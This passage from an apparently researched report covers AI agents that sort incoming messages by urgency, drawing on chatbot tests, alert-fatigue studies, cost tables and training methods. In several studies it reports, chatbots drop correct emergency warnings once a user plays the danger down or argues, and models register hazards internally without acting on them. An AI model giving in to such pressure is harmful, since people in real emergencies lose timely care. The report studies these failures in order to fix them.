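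The Kenyan tests included nine scenarios in which the user played down an emergency. At first the chatbot kept its warning in two of them. After the repairs it did so in all nine, whether it ran on ChatGPT or MedGemma. In one conversation the repaired chatbot kept its warning after the user played down the emergency six times in a row, including with "literally just a tiny amount" and a complaint about wasting the hospital's time.

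Some failures came from the software around the model, so the team had to change more than the prompt. The chatbot closed a conversation whenever the user said "thanks" or "sawa" (Swahili for "okay"), even if a danger was unresolved. In another case, it referred a woman to a clinician and returned her to the main menu. Her next message, about voices telling her to harm her baby, reached neither the model nor a person. The team blocked the chatbot from closing a conversation while a serious concern was open, and sent referred users to a queue with a human operator. They also rewrote the routing rules, which had listed no pregnancy-related triggers for an emergency.

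Mittal and Mundhra work for UserTrace, which developed the SIM-UT framework and stands to gain if chatbot makers decide they need such tests. The other four authors are affiliated with organisations that run or host the chatbots and benefit from a successful repair. The comparison also has technical weaknesses. It covers only nine scenarios, and the same Claude model played the users and graded the chatbots. In the early Kenyan rounds, the chatbot carried over its memory from one simulated user to the next, which may have caused some of the failures. The transcripts are more convincing than the count because a reader can see the chatbot give the right advice and then abandon it.

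The repair was also incomplete. In South Africa, a simulated parent described a child with signs of meningitis after an ear infection. The repaired chatbot refused seven times to say that the child could wait until morning, but it never recommended anything more urgent than visiting a clinic or pharmacy soon.

### Other tests of pressure and played-down symptoms

In *MedPRESS*, Joy and Farhan (2026) found the same weakness using 600 scripted conversations in which a patient starts with an unsafe belief and then argues for it over four more messages. Across 20 models, 5.9% of the first answers supported the belief. The share rose to 58.5% after the patient cited personal experience and to 75.7% after a final demand for agreement. Explicit instructions not to give in lowered the average across all five answers from 58.0% to 43.9%.

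These patients push much harder than someone who adds "probably just the cold weather". Most of the models were also small or fairly old, and GPT-5.4-Mini, the most resistant, supported the unsafe belief in 21.9% of its answers. The low rate in the first answers suggests that designers should record the model's urgency rating before the sender can argue.

Models can also recognise that a patient is understating their symptoms without adjusting for it when they judge urgency. In *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), simulated patients revealed their symptoms one at a time. Some reported them accurately, while others exaggerated them, minimised them or insisted on a diagnosis they had found online. The strongest of the seven open models gave the patient's true reporting style a probability of about 80% by the middle of the conversation. Yet the models' errors about urgency stayed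 roughly the same as they gathered more information. Adding a model's own guess about the style to its prompt helped several models, but not reliably.

Conversation itself may make models worse at judging urgency. When simulated patients reported their symptoms accurately, five of the seven models gave the correct urgency level a probability 5 to 17 percentage points lower after a conversation than when they received the symptoms directly. The two largest models showed no clear difference. The Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models tested are now old, and the simulated patient may have made some facts less clear when rewording them. Still, a designer could have one model talk to the sender and another set the urgency from a plain list of the facts collected.

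### Rules for questions and answers

If a message already contains a danger sign, the agent should escalate first and ask afterwards. No likely answer would make it safe for the woman bleeding at 18 weeks to wait, so asking first could only delay her care. The agent can send the refill message straight to the same-day queue and ask about the tightness while the message waits there. If the patient reports pain spreading to the arm, the agent treats the message as an emergency. Escalating first gives up part of the saving in the earlier calculation, because staff will open some messages before a reassuring answer arrives.

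Asking first is reasonable when waiting does little harm. The Indian chatbot asks one to three questions about chest pain or unclear medication, and refers the person to a clinician if the answers don't settle the matter. It decides who can join an eight-week exercise programme, so a short delay matters less than enrolling the wrong person. In tests using 43 scenarios that physiotherapists had labelled in advance, 4 of the chatbot's 18 enrolments were wrong before the team revised it, and none of 14 were wrong afterwards.

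A second rule is that the agent may lower the urgency only for facts that experts have listed in advance as removing a particular danger. The Kenyan conversations show why requiring any new fact would be too loose. Mittal and colleagues describe the users as adding no new clinical information, but "it's basically stopped" and "I'm not in any pain" could count as new facts, even though they don't rule out the danger. The organisation's software can enforce the stricter rule by storing the highest urgency level so far, which the model can raise but not lower on its own.

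That restriction will sometimes keep a harmless message in the fast queue. The repaired Kenyan chatbot kept its warning about the baby's movements even when the user said her midwife disagreed. The midwife might have examined her and been right, but the chatbot had no way to check. A person could phone the midwife, so a reassurance that conflicts with the warning is a good reason for human review. The restriction also can't correct a rating that was too low to begin with, as in the South African meningitis case.

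Finally, if the sender doesn't answer, the agent should treat the message as at least as urgent as it was before the question, because silence is no reason to think the danger is smaller. The same applies to a reply that doesn't answer the question, such as "thanks, just the refill please". Suppose 300 of the 1,000 senders in the earlier example never reply, and 6% of them, or 18, have an urgent problem. Filing their messages as routine would cost 3,600, while escalating them would cost 1,410.

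### When the reply takes hours

In a live chat, the sender will probably answer within a minute or two, but someone who emails a clinic at ten in the evening may not see the question until morning. In the example with 1,000 messages, asking first saves 1,830 compared with escalating everything, but the 48 urgent senders who answer yes have to wait until they reply. If the wait adds more than about 38 for each of them, or a fifth of what a miss adds, asking first no longer saves anything. A delay of a few hours after a stroke could easily do that much harm. The same delay would matter far less for a serious side effect that a drug company has 15 days to report, unless the patient is still taking the medicine.

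The agent can avoid most of the delay by asking as soon as the message arrives and keeping the message's place in the queue. A nurse who reaches the refill message before the patient has replied can phone the patient. The organisation also needs to set a deadline, perhaps ten minutes in a chat and an hour or two by email during working hours, after which the agent escalates the message even if the sender hasn't answered. The deadline should run from when the message arrived, so that a second question doesn't extend it. If nobody will read the fast queue until morning, the agent has to alert someone on call or tell the sender where to get help.

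The agent should include brief instructions with its question in case the sender gets worse. For the refill message, it could write: "Does the tightness spread to your arm or jaw, or are you sweating or short of breath? If so, call an ambulance now and don't wait for our reply." A long list of warnings would make the question harder to find, as it did in the dizziness example.

Shops and banks can often reduce the risk while they wait for the sender's answer. The shop can tell the customer to unplug the scorched charger before asking whether it smoked. A bank can hold a suspicious payment while it asks who told the customer to buy gift cards. The answer is likely to be useful, since one more reply made Ma and colleagues' scam classifier more accurate.

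A moderation agent has to be more careful about whom it asks. It can ask the person who sent the joke report where the meetup is and exactly what the other player wrote. Asking the player whether he means to bring a knife could warn him that someone has reported him, and he could say he was joking. The agent should pass the report to a human moderator before waiting for an answer, because the reply may not come before Saturday.

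## What false alarms cost, and when extra caution backfires

An organisation can make any of the five options more cautious, for example by lowering the cut-off or handing more messages to people. Whether this helps depends on how rare emergencies are and how well people read flagged messages as their number grows, even if a miss is 40 times as bad as a false alarm, as in the earlier cost formula.

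### One queue of 100,000 messages

Suppose a support desk receives 100,000 messages a month, of which 500 (0.5%) are urgent. Its agent has a sensitivity of 90%. The table compares two levels of specificity.

| | Specificity 95% | Specificity 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages caught | 450 | 450 |
| Urgent messages missed | 50 | 50 |
| False alarms | 4,975 | 995 |
| Precision | 8% | 31% |
| Flags opened per emergency found | 12 | 3 |

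In a month with 21 working days, staff would open about 258 flagged messages a day at the lower specificity and 69 at the higher one, and would find 21 emergencies a day in either case.

Raising sensitivity barely improves precision. An agent that caught 99% of urgent messages with a specificity of 95% would still be right about only 9% of its flags. The queue holds 199 non-urgent messages for every urgent one, so in 100,000 messages, one percentage point of specificity changes the number of false alarms by 995, while one point of sensitivity changes the number of emergencies caught by five.

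Suppose the organisation lowers the cut-off, which raises sensitivity to 96% and reduces specificity to 85%. The agent catches 30 more emergencies but raises 9,950 more false alarms, about 332 for each extra catch. At the earlier costs of 200 for a missed emergency and 5 for a false alarm, no more than 40 are justified. If a false alarm takes only a quick look, at a cost of 0.5, the limit rises to 400 and the change is worthwhile. Both calculations assume that staff read all of the roughly 15,000 flagged messages with equal care.

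### Alerts that clinicians override

Medical record systems often display an alert when a doctor prescribes a drug that could interact with another. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a review in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Many of those overrides were justified, so the rates alone don't show that clinicians had stopped paying attention.

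Ancker's team tested whether volume was the cause by analysing the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from 2010 to mid-2013. The clinicians received about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. The likelihood that a clinician would accept a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder per visit, and by 10% with each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient.

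Other results from the study fit the theory of alert fatigue less well. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders, and responses to six new reminders did not decline over time. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted reminders more often. Earlier research was divided too. The review of override rates found no link between the number of alerts and the share overridden, but in another study, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

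*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a hospital where staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. A redesign cut alerts by 75%, and acceptance improved. But acceptance would have risen even if nobody had paid closer attention, because the remaining alerts were more relevant.

All these alerts interrupted people who were busy with something else. The findings therefore apply better to agents that interrupt staff during other work than to agents that flag messages for reviewers who spend their shift opening them. The effect of repetition could matter for both. A patient with long-standing chest pain might mention it in every refill request, and a reviewer who has dismissed the flag five times may dismiss the sixth even though the pain has changed. An agent could reduce this risk by showing what is new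 since the last flag.

### Why people miss what they rarely see

Low precision may cause misses even when reviewers have plenty of time. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of the targets they were searching for when half the trials contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare.

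Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to say that one was present, in effect raising their own cut-off, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. An organisation that lowers its agent's cut-off could therefore lead its reviewers to raise theirs.

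The laboratory results may exaggerate the problem. The effect was larger when participants were told after every trial whether they had been right, feedback that reviewers seldom get. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias. Finally, the experiments compared rare targets with targets that appeared about half the time. Lowering the cut-off in the worked queue only reduces the share of flagged messages that are urgent from 8% to 3%, which may have a much smaller effect.

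Two experiments used emails instead of images, with conflicting results. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, gave participants 300 emails to process in a simulated office job, and 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails were attacks. Attacks were most likely to succeed when they were rarest. Wei (2023), in *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, tried to replicate such findings with a larger set of real emails. Miss rates did not differ significantly between groups that saw phishing in 1%, 3%, 5% or 20% of messages. At a rate of 1%, each of Sawyer and Hancock's participants saw only about three attacks, so experiments of this size can't measure the effect precisely.

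If the effect does apply to messages, it should be strongest in the routine pile. With the original cut-off, that pile contains 50 urgent messages among 94,575, or about one in 1,900. Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox", in which automation removes most of the attacks and people become worse at spotting the rest. A support desk should not count on its refund staff to catch urgent messages the agent missed.

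The effect is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies, including having two people search together and forcing slower responses. Only bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback improved detection, but they also increased false alarms. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed most misses to drifting attention. If that is right, shorter reviewing shifts might help.

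### Floods of reports from online platforms

American law requires online companies to report suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) through its CyberTipline. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports in 2025. The centre escalated more than 53,000 of them as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger, which is about 0.25%, half the base rate in the worked queue.

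About one report in 20 came from Amazon, which had scanned images and videos from the public web before using them to train AI models. Amazon filed 1,098,047 reports, later found that 99.6% were false positives, and retracted all but 4,376. The reports were also hard to act on. According to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), the head of the CyberTipline said they contained almost no information. Amazon has since changed its detection system, and NCMEC says the company's reports improved in early 2026.

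A company that has to report suspicious material but doesn't pay for reading the reports has little reason to keep its false alarm rate low. The same can happen inside an organisation if one department runs the routing agent and another reads the requests it flags.

Volume can be a problem even when precision is good. Germany's federal police, the BKA, received 205,728 reports through NCMEC in 2024. According to *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (2025), a joint government press release from BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 106,353 of them were criminally relevant under German law. That is a precision of 52%, far better than the 8% in the worked queue, yet heise online's *Sexual abuse* describes BKA officials as overwhelmed.

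Some reports are useless even if the suspicion is correct. More than 10% of the reports that companies sent to NCMEC in 2025 had too little information to show where the offence took place. In Newser's *US Child Abuse Investigators* (2026), American investigators complain that Meta's automated tools send them "junk" they often can't use to build a case. Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* concludes that low-quality reports make it harder for police to prioritise accurately, although it also calls the CyberTipline enormously valuable and credits it with rescuing children.

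These accounts are good evidence that poor reports waste investigators' time, but none measures how many urgent cases investigators missed as a result. A routing agent should therefore send the evidence along with the flag. A reviewer who sees "the casing is scorched on one side" highlighted can decide much faster than one who sees only "safety risk: high".

### A projection for emergency departments

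Ashour (2026) gives a more favourable estimate of the downside of extra caution. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, a review of 27 studies, projects that AI-assisted triage could miss 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients per 10,000 emergency visits but cause 45 to 120 additional false escalations. Ashour calculated these figures from sensitivities and specificities in published studies rather than observing them in a hospital, and typically assumed that 5% to 10% of patients were critically ill when a study gave no figure.

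Even the worst combination produces 120 false escalations for 12 extra catches, or ten per catch, which is well within the limit of 40. But this ratio depends on how many patients are critically ill. If 5% are, there are 19 other patients for each critically ill one. The worked queue has 199, so the same changes in sensitivity and specificity would produce about 105 false alarms per extra catch there instead of ten. The projection also assumes that workload rises in proportion to the number of errors, so it doesn't allow for overloaded staff missing more of the patients the system flags.

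### An agent told when not to escalate

Designers can also try to limit false alarms by telling the agent what does not justify escalation. Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026), in *From Days to Minutes*, did this with Sentinel, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 that sorts blood pressure, oxygen and weight readings from patients at home. Sentinel can look up a patient's history before choosing one of four levels, from an emergency that needs contact within an hour to no issue. Its instructions tell it not to escalate a case solely because the patient has had no recent contact with a clinician, has a long-standing uncontrolled disease, or has many conditions without signs of sudden instability.

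The researchers compared Sentinel with the majority view of three clinicians on 467 readings. It rated 105 readings too high and 38 too low. Two language models sorted the 105 by cause and attributed about 15 to a lack of recent clinical contact. This was one of the grounds that the instructions said were not enough on their own to justify escalation, so Sentinel may have had other reasons in those cases. The instructions also favoured the emergency level in close calls where immediate danger was possible but uncertain. The study can't show how many false alarms the restrictions prevented, because the researchers never ran Sentinel without them.

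Some of the 105 may not have been false alarms. Two physicians re-examined the 17 largest disagreements and eventually agreed that all 17 readings deserved more urgency than the majority had given them, though not always as much as Sentinel had. But the physicians could read Sentinel's reasoning, which may have influenced them, and the company that built Sentinel ran the study.

The comparison with simple thresholds is more revealing. The table counts a reading as urgent if the clinicians wanted action within a day.

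| System | Urgent readings missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | 12 of 104 | 52 of 363 |
| Fixed thresholds | 2 of 104 | 148 of 363 |

Kim and colleagues prefer Sentinel because too many alerts overwhelmed staff in earlier monitoring trials. If a miss counts as 200 and a false alarm as 5, however, Sentinel's mistakes total 2,660 and the thresholds' only 1,140. The thresholds had no emergency level, so they put all 24 emergencies in a one-day queue with 226 other readings. Adding 60 for each of those delays, as in the earlier cost matrix, brings the thresholds' total to 2,580, about the same as Sentinel's. Sentinel's advantage therefore depends on how much the thresholds' 96 extra false alarms would wear down staff, which the study did not measure.

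Sentinel used measurements instead of messages, and 22% of its cases were urgent. At the same specificity of about 86%, it would raise roughly 14,000 false alarms a month in the worked example's queue.

### The case for looking anyway

People who favour caution can reply that most false alarms take only seconds to dismiss. In the Sentinel study, individual clinicians' median time per reading ranged from 7 to 28 seconds, with the patient's history already on the screen. At 28 seconds each, the 15,405 messages flagged with the lower cut-off would take 120 hours a month to read, compared with 42 hours for the original 5,425. Many organisations would accept another 78 hours of staff time to catch 30 more emergencies.

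This argument works only if the quick look is reliable. When two of the clinicians agreed that a reading needed action within a day, the third agreed only 69.5% of the time, even though they could take as long as they wanted. However, this figure compares clinicians with their colleagues' opinions, not with what happened to the patients.

A false alarm takes little effort to check only if the flag goes to staff. If the agent automatically tells senders to visit a hospital, some may make an unnecessary trip. In one study covered by *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a triage tool gave overly urgent advice in 10 of 126 assessments, and 60% of the people who received it intended to follow it.

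Reviewing messages in stages can reduce the number of false alarms that reach specialists. Suppose first readers dismiss 90% of the original 4,975 false alarms and mistakenly dismiss 5% of the 450 real emergencies. Specialists then receive about 925 messages, of which 46% are urgent. The first readers still see mostly false alarms, though, and people at each extra stage can dismiss a real danger, as in the Tumbler Ridge case.

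An organisation can also pay for more staff to read incoming messages. A Bundestag paper reports that the BKA has expanded its specialised units in response to the volume of reports. Kim and colleagues contrast two trials of home monitoring for heart failure. Over six months in Tele-HF, the average patient generated 35 alerts that required staff contact. Staff had no set procedure for responding, and patients did no better. TIM-HF2 had doctors on duty around the clock and clear procedures, and deaths fell by 30%. The trials differed in other ways, so staffing may not explain the whole difference, but TIM-HF2 shows that a well-staffed service can use a stream of alerts to improve care.

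### When reviewers miss more as the pile grows

The worked queue can show when each side is right. The table adds a third, stricter setting with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity. One column assumes that reviewers always miss 5% of the urgent messages they open. The last column assumes that the share they miss rises by one percentage point for every 1,000 flags a month, so they miss about 5% with the original cut-off and 15% with the lower one.

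| Cut-off | Flags | Urgent messages flagged | Found, steady reviewers | Found, tiring reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 1,395 | 400 | 380 | 394 |
| Original | 5,425 | 450 | 428 | 426 |
| Lower | 15,405 | 480 | 456 | 406 |

Steady reviewers find the most emergencies with the lowest cut-off. If reviewers tire, they find 20 fewer emergencies with it than with the original cut-off, even though the agent flags 30 more of them. The two cut-offs give the same result if reviewers miss about 0.6% more for every 1,000 flags. None of the experiments gives this rate for an inbox, so an organisation would have to measure it with its own staff.

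If a small clinic receives 1,000 messages a month with the same share of emergencies, the lower cut-off produces about 154 flags, or seven a day. That volume is unlikely to tire the staff, so the clinic can be cautious. A gaming platform with millions of reports can't lower its cut-off as freely.

Hiring more reviewers helps if they miss emergencies because each of them has too much to read. With nearly three times as many reviewers, each would handle as many flags as before, and together they would find about 454 emergencies at the lower cut-off. But if reviewers miss emergencies because so few flagged messages are urgent, hiring won't help, because only 3% of the flags each reviewer sees would still be real.

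A second automatic check addresses both problems. Suppose it removes 80% of the false alarms at the lower cut-off and loses 2% of the urgent messages. Reviewers then receive about 3,455 flags, 14% of them urgent. Even if they tire at the rate in the table, they find about 454 emergencies, as many as the enlarged team finds. Keeping the loss to 2% would be hard, because the extra emergencies that a lower cut-off catches are likely to be the ones with buried signals, which both checks may misread.

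## What training can repair

Training can change how an agent reads a message, which cut-offs, handovers and extra reviewers don't, so it could reduce misses and false alarms at the same time. The right kind of training depends on why agents miss buried signals, and researchers disagree about that. If an agent doesn't detect the scorched casing in the charger message, it needs examples of dangers described in that way. If it detects the casing and still chooses "refund", the fault lies in how it turns what it has read into a label, and fixing that may not require training. Yamin and colleagues got GPT-5-mini to catch more emergencies just by stating in the prompt how bad a miss would be.

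### Hazards that never reach the answer

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) argue that models detect dangers but fail to act on them. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, 400 patient messages and notes, 144 of which contained a hazard such as an allergic reaction or a dangerous combination of drugs. Software searched the model's free-text replies for phrases such as "call 911" or "same day" and found them for 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45%.

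Basu and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the numbers the model computes internally as it reads. The classifier's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.982, meaning it had a 98.2% chance of scoring a randomly chosen hazard above a randomly chosen harmless case, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that the model holds nearly all the information it needs but does not use it.

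If so, changing those internal numbers while the model writes might repair its answers. The team tried four ways of doing this.

| Method | Misses repaired | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting labelled medical concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Raising features linked to hazards | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Patching one layer, strongest setting | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steering towards correct detections, strongest setting | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

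The first method used a different model, Steerling-8B, which has an internal layer of named concepts that researchers can turn up or down. Suppressing random concepts repaired 26 misses and lost 29 correct detections, so the choice of concepts made no clear difference. The last two methods pushed Qwen's internal state towards its average state for the hazards it had reported. The best of the four methods failed to repair 76% of the misses.

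### Checking the gap

Basu and colleagues describe a gap of 53 percentage points, which they get by subtracting the model's sensitivity (45%) from the classifier's AUROC (98.2%). That difference has no clear meaning, because sensitivity depends on where a system draws the line between urgent and routine, while AUROC measures only how well it ranks cases. Accuracy allows a fairer comparison. The classifier sorted 96% of the 400 cases correctly, and the model's replies were correct in 70%. The classifier made only 15 mistakes, so it caught at least 129 of the 144 hazards, or about 90%.

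The 45% figure is also too low because the list of phrases didn't cover advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better list raised the model's measured sensitivity to 73%. Apparently, about half of the 79 replies counted as misses did recommend action. The gap between 73% and at least 90% is still worth closing, but it is much smaller than 53 points.

Basu's classifier may also have learned partly to recognise the prose of the doctor who wrote half of the 400 cases for research. The other half were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the American insurance programme for people on low incomes. The doctor's half contained 132 of the 144 hazards, and the real half contained 188 of the 256 harmless cases. A classifier that used only which half a case came from would have an AUROC of about 0.83.

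That can't be the whole explanation, though. Pairing every hazard with every harmless case gives 36,864 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.982 means the classifier misordered roughly 680 of them. Even if all 680 were among the 8,976 pairs that lie wholly within the doctor's half, it would still have ordered 92% of those correctly. But only 2,256 pairs consist entirely of real messages, so it could have ordered as few as 70% of those correctly. Its 15 mistakes could also include all 12 real hazards. The study therefore can't show how well the model's internal state separates dangerous from routine messages of the kind a routing agent reads.

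Even within the doctor's half, the classifier may be picking up vocabulary more than any judgement about danger. Its AUROC was already 0.96 at the earliest of the model's 28 layers, before the model had done much processing. A word such as "overdose" might be enough to separate many of these cases, but a message that buries its urgency may not contain such a word.

### Evidence from other models

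Qwen 2.5 7B dates from 2024 and is far smaller than the models many organisations now use, so the size of its gap may not apply to them. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* examined the internals of three other small open models as they processed 60 triage cases, all from one benchmark, which avoids the problem of mixed sources. While the models were processing the cases, a classifier could separate emergencies from other cases with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00. At the point where the models chose an answer, the AUROC fell to between 0.80 and 0.88 for two of them and to about 0.5, no better than guessing, for the third. This fits the idea that information about urgency fades before the model chooses a label. The paper cautions that a model doesn't necessarily use everything a classifier can read from it.

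Results also vary with the task. In *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026), the same Qwen model answered questions from retrieved documents, some of them contradictory, and a similar classifier predicted dangerous answers with an accuracy of only 0.645.

Larger models show a related weakness in conversations. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, transcripts of triage nurses talking to patients. The models rated urgency after the first four turns, which cover the main complaint, and again at four later points. Their ratings did not improve as they read more. Deleting the later turns barely changed the ratings, while deleting the first four affected them at every stage.

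When the researchers asked Claude and GPT to list warning signs in the later turns, the two models agreed on an average of 3.8 signs per conversation for the most urgent patients and 1.8 for the least urgent. So the models could find the signs, but the signs did not change their urgency ratings. Three clinicians who read 50 of the same conversations scored between 0.89 and 0.94 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement with the correct urgency level and 1 is perfect agreement. The best model scored 0.295. Letting the models reason before answering did not help most of them.

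This resembles the refill message, where the stated request comes first and the tight chest second. However, language models wrote most of the conversations, and nobody checked the lists of warning signs against a clinician's. The result also seems to conflict with Yamin and colleagues' finding that models ranked emergencies well. One likely reason is that their vignettes gave every fact in one tidy description.

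The gap between reading and acting looks smaller elsewhere. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), a test on cancer treatment, models named the correct next step in their reasoning but then chose something else in 3.1% to 9.1% of cases. But *Seeing Is Not Acting* (2026) compared clinical agents and found only a weak correlation (0.37) between how well they recognised evidence and how well they chose the next action.

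### Roman script in six languages

*Script Gap* compares how often the two kinds of failure occur in each language. The researchers collected the errors that one model, Qwen3-32B, made when labelling health messages typed in Roman letters. They then used GPT-5.1 to judge from the model's reasoning whether it had understood each message. It had understood the message in 73% of the Hindi errors, 26% of the Telugu errors and 19% of the Kannada errors. Across all six languages, the figure was about 45% of 657 errors.

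Training the model to choose better labels could therefore help Hindi speakers, but it would do little for a Kannada speaker whose message the model can't understand. That patient needs a model that understands Kannada better, or a translation step.

The four strongest models caught emergencies almost as often in Roman script (65%) as in native script (67%). Most of the extra errors in Roman script were routine questions that the models labelled as having too little information. The researchers sent only the messages with that label through a second pass, in which the model rewrote them in native script and reasoned about them before choosing again. On Roman-script messages, this raised GPT-4o's sensitivity from 64% to 69% and that of a larger Qwen model from 64% to 72%, without any training. Using the second pass on every message lowered GPT-4o's sensitivity to 52%.

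### Making misses count for more

A classifier learns by adjusting itself to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its probabilities are on labelled examples. To weight misses more heavily, a designer multiplies the loss on urgent messages by a weight, w. If p is the probability of urgency that the classifier gives a message, the loss is

−w × ln(p) for an urgent message, and −ln(1 − p) for any other.

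With w = 1, this is the standard loss. If the charger message is urgent and the classifier gives that a 6% probability, the loss is 2.8 with w = 1 and 113 with w = 40. The larger loss makes the classifier change much more in response to that example.

Suppose 100 training messages look like the charger message and six of them are urgent. Standard training would teach the classifier to give such messages a 6% probability of being urgent. If each urgent message is given a weight of 40, the six count as 240 against 94 harmless ones, so the classifier learns a probability of 240/334, or 72%, and flags these messages at an ordinary 50% cut-off. Lowering the standard classifier's cut-off to 2.4% would have the same effect without retraining. A designer who does both counts the harm of a miss twice, and the agent will escalate messages whose true probability of being urgent is as low as 0.06%.

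Unlike a cut-off, weighting can help a small classifier that lacks the capacity to learn every distinction in its training data, by making it concentrate on those that separate urgent messages from the rest. It can also help a language model that outputs a risk level without a score. Such a model learns to predict every token (a word or part of a word) in a sample answer, so an answer with a one-token risk level and a 60-token explanation mostly teaches it to write explanations. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026), which concerns air traffic messages, gives risk-level tokens a weight of 2 and explanation tokens a weight of 0.5. In this example, that raises the risk level's share of the training loss from under 2% to about 6%. The paper also doubles the weight of the most dangerous examples.

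With several levels of urgency, the penalty can grow with the size of the mistake. Qiang and colleagues multiply the number of levels by which an answer is wrong by a constant that is larger for under-triage than for over-triage. They then average this penalty over all the levels, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, so training discourages even a small probability on a dangerous answer.

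Measured gains from weighting are inconsistent. In *Severity-Aware Weighted Loss for Arabic Medical Text Generation* (2026), every model tested did better with at least one weighted version than with standard training. Moderate weights gave the best balance, while heavy ones made results less stable. The study evaluated the text the models wrote, not how many emergencies they caught. In *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026), every weighting method won on some datasets and lost on others.

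In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) trained a classifier to find hate, crime, self-harm and other harmful content in Polish text. Giving more weight to categories where mistakes matter more improved its scores on data like the training set but lowered them on an unfamiliar test set, where its probabilities also became less accurate. An organisation that checked only familiar messages would have thought the change was an improvement.

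### Rewriting urgent messages in casual words

Weighting can't teach a model a pattern that its training data lacks. Few organisations have many confirmed examples of buried signals, but most have some plainly worded emergencies, which a language model can rewrite to bury the signs of urgency.

1. Experts confirm which of the original messages are urgent.
2. The designer sets some originals aside for testing, so that two versions of one message never appear in both the training set and the test.
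3. A language model rewrites the rest. It makes the danger vaguer, adds a "probably nothing", or moves it into a routine request.
4. A person checks that the danger is still there, and the rewrite keeps the label "urgent".

The message "I've had tightness in my chest since yesterday, is that serious?" could be rewritten as the refill message. The check in the fourth step matters because a rewrite can remove the sign of danger. If the model writes "I've been a bit off since yesterday", the agent learns from the label to treat any vague complaint as an emergency. A rewrite that adds a genuinely reassuring fact, such as a normal check-up that morning, has the same problem.

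*Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) describes 13 student-led projects, two of which bear on this method. In one, a Llama model rewrote 1,200 clean symptom descriptions to include repetition, personal stories and off-topic remarks, while the diagnosis was kept as the label. Between the clean and messiest versions, accuracy fell from 97% to 87% for the most robust classifier and from 94% to 78% for a simple word-based one. Irrelevant talk alone can therefore cause a classifier to miss medical facts.

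The other project measured the benefit of training on messy text. GPT-4.1-mini wrote 8,556 ambulance reports, and the researchers added transcription errors to some of them. Leaving the noisy versions out of training lowered the score by 6.6 points for choosing a hospital care area and by 10.6 points for choosing a specialist. A similar gain for buried signs of urgency is plausible but unproven, because played-down danger differs from hurried speech and transcription errors.

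Messages about some dangers are hard to rewrite because commercial models refuse to do it. When Górski and colleagues asked for 200 synthetic messages about self-harm, a content filter let through only 14. The researchers made the rest by combining phrases from templates, which probably gave the classifier less varied language to learn from.

### Pairing each danger with a harmless twin

If every casual message in the training set is urgent, the agent may learn that a casual tone signals urgency. It would then flag "My parcel is late, probably just the weather" as urgent. To prevent this, the designer can pair each casual, urgent message with one that has the same tone, length and structure but describes no danger.

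| Urgent message | Harmless twin |
|---|---|
| "The casing is scorched on one side." | "The casing is scratched on one side." |
| "Now he says he's bringing a knife to the meetup on Saturday lol." | "Now he says he's bringing a kazoo to the meetup on Saturday lol." |
| "My chest has been a bit tight since yesterday, probably just the cold weather." | "My hands have been a bit dry since yesterday, probably just the cold weather." |

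The messages in each pair differ only in the fact that indicates danger, so the agent can't use tone to tell them apart. In some pairs, the harmless message should keep the alarming word, as in "He only ever uses the knife in the game lol." Otherwise the agent could pass this training by memorising a list of words. The pairs used by UrgentSFT and UrgentReward, the ranking methods described earlier, do not isolate the danger this way, because their messages differ in many respects.

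The case for matched twins in routing is inferred from how classifiers learn, not based on a measured gain. The evidence that a shortage of harmless examples causes trouble is stronger. Górski and colleagues first set their classifier's cut-offs on a test set with almost no safe text, and the classifier flagged every safe message as "crime". Resetting the cut-offs on a balanced sample made the classifier usable, but it caught fewer of the hostile prompts.

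### Rewards that punish misses

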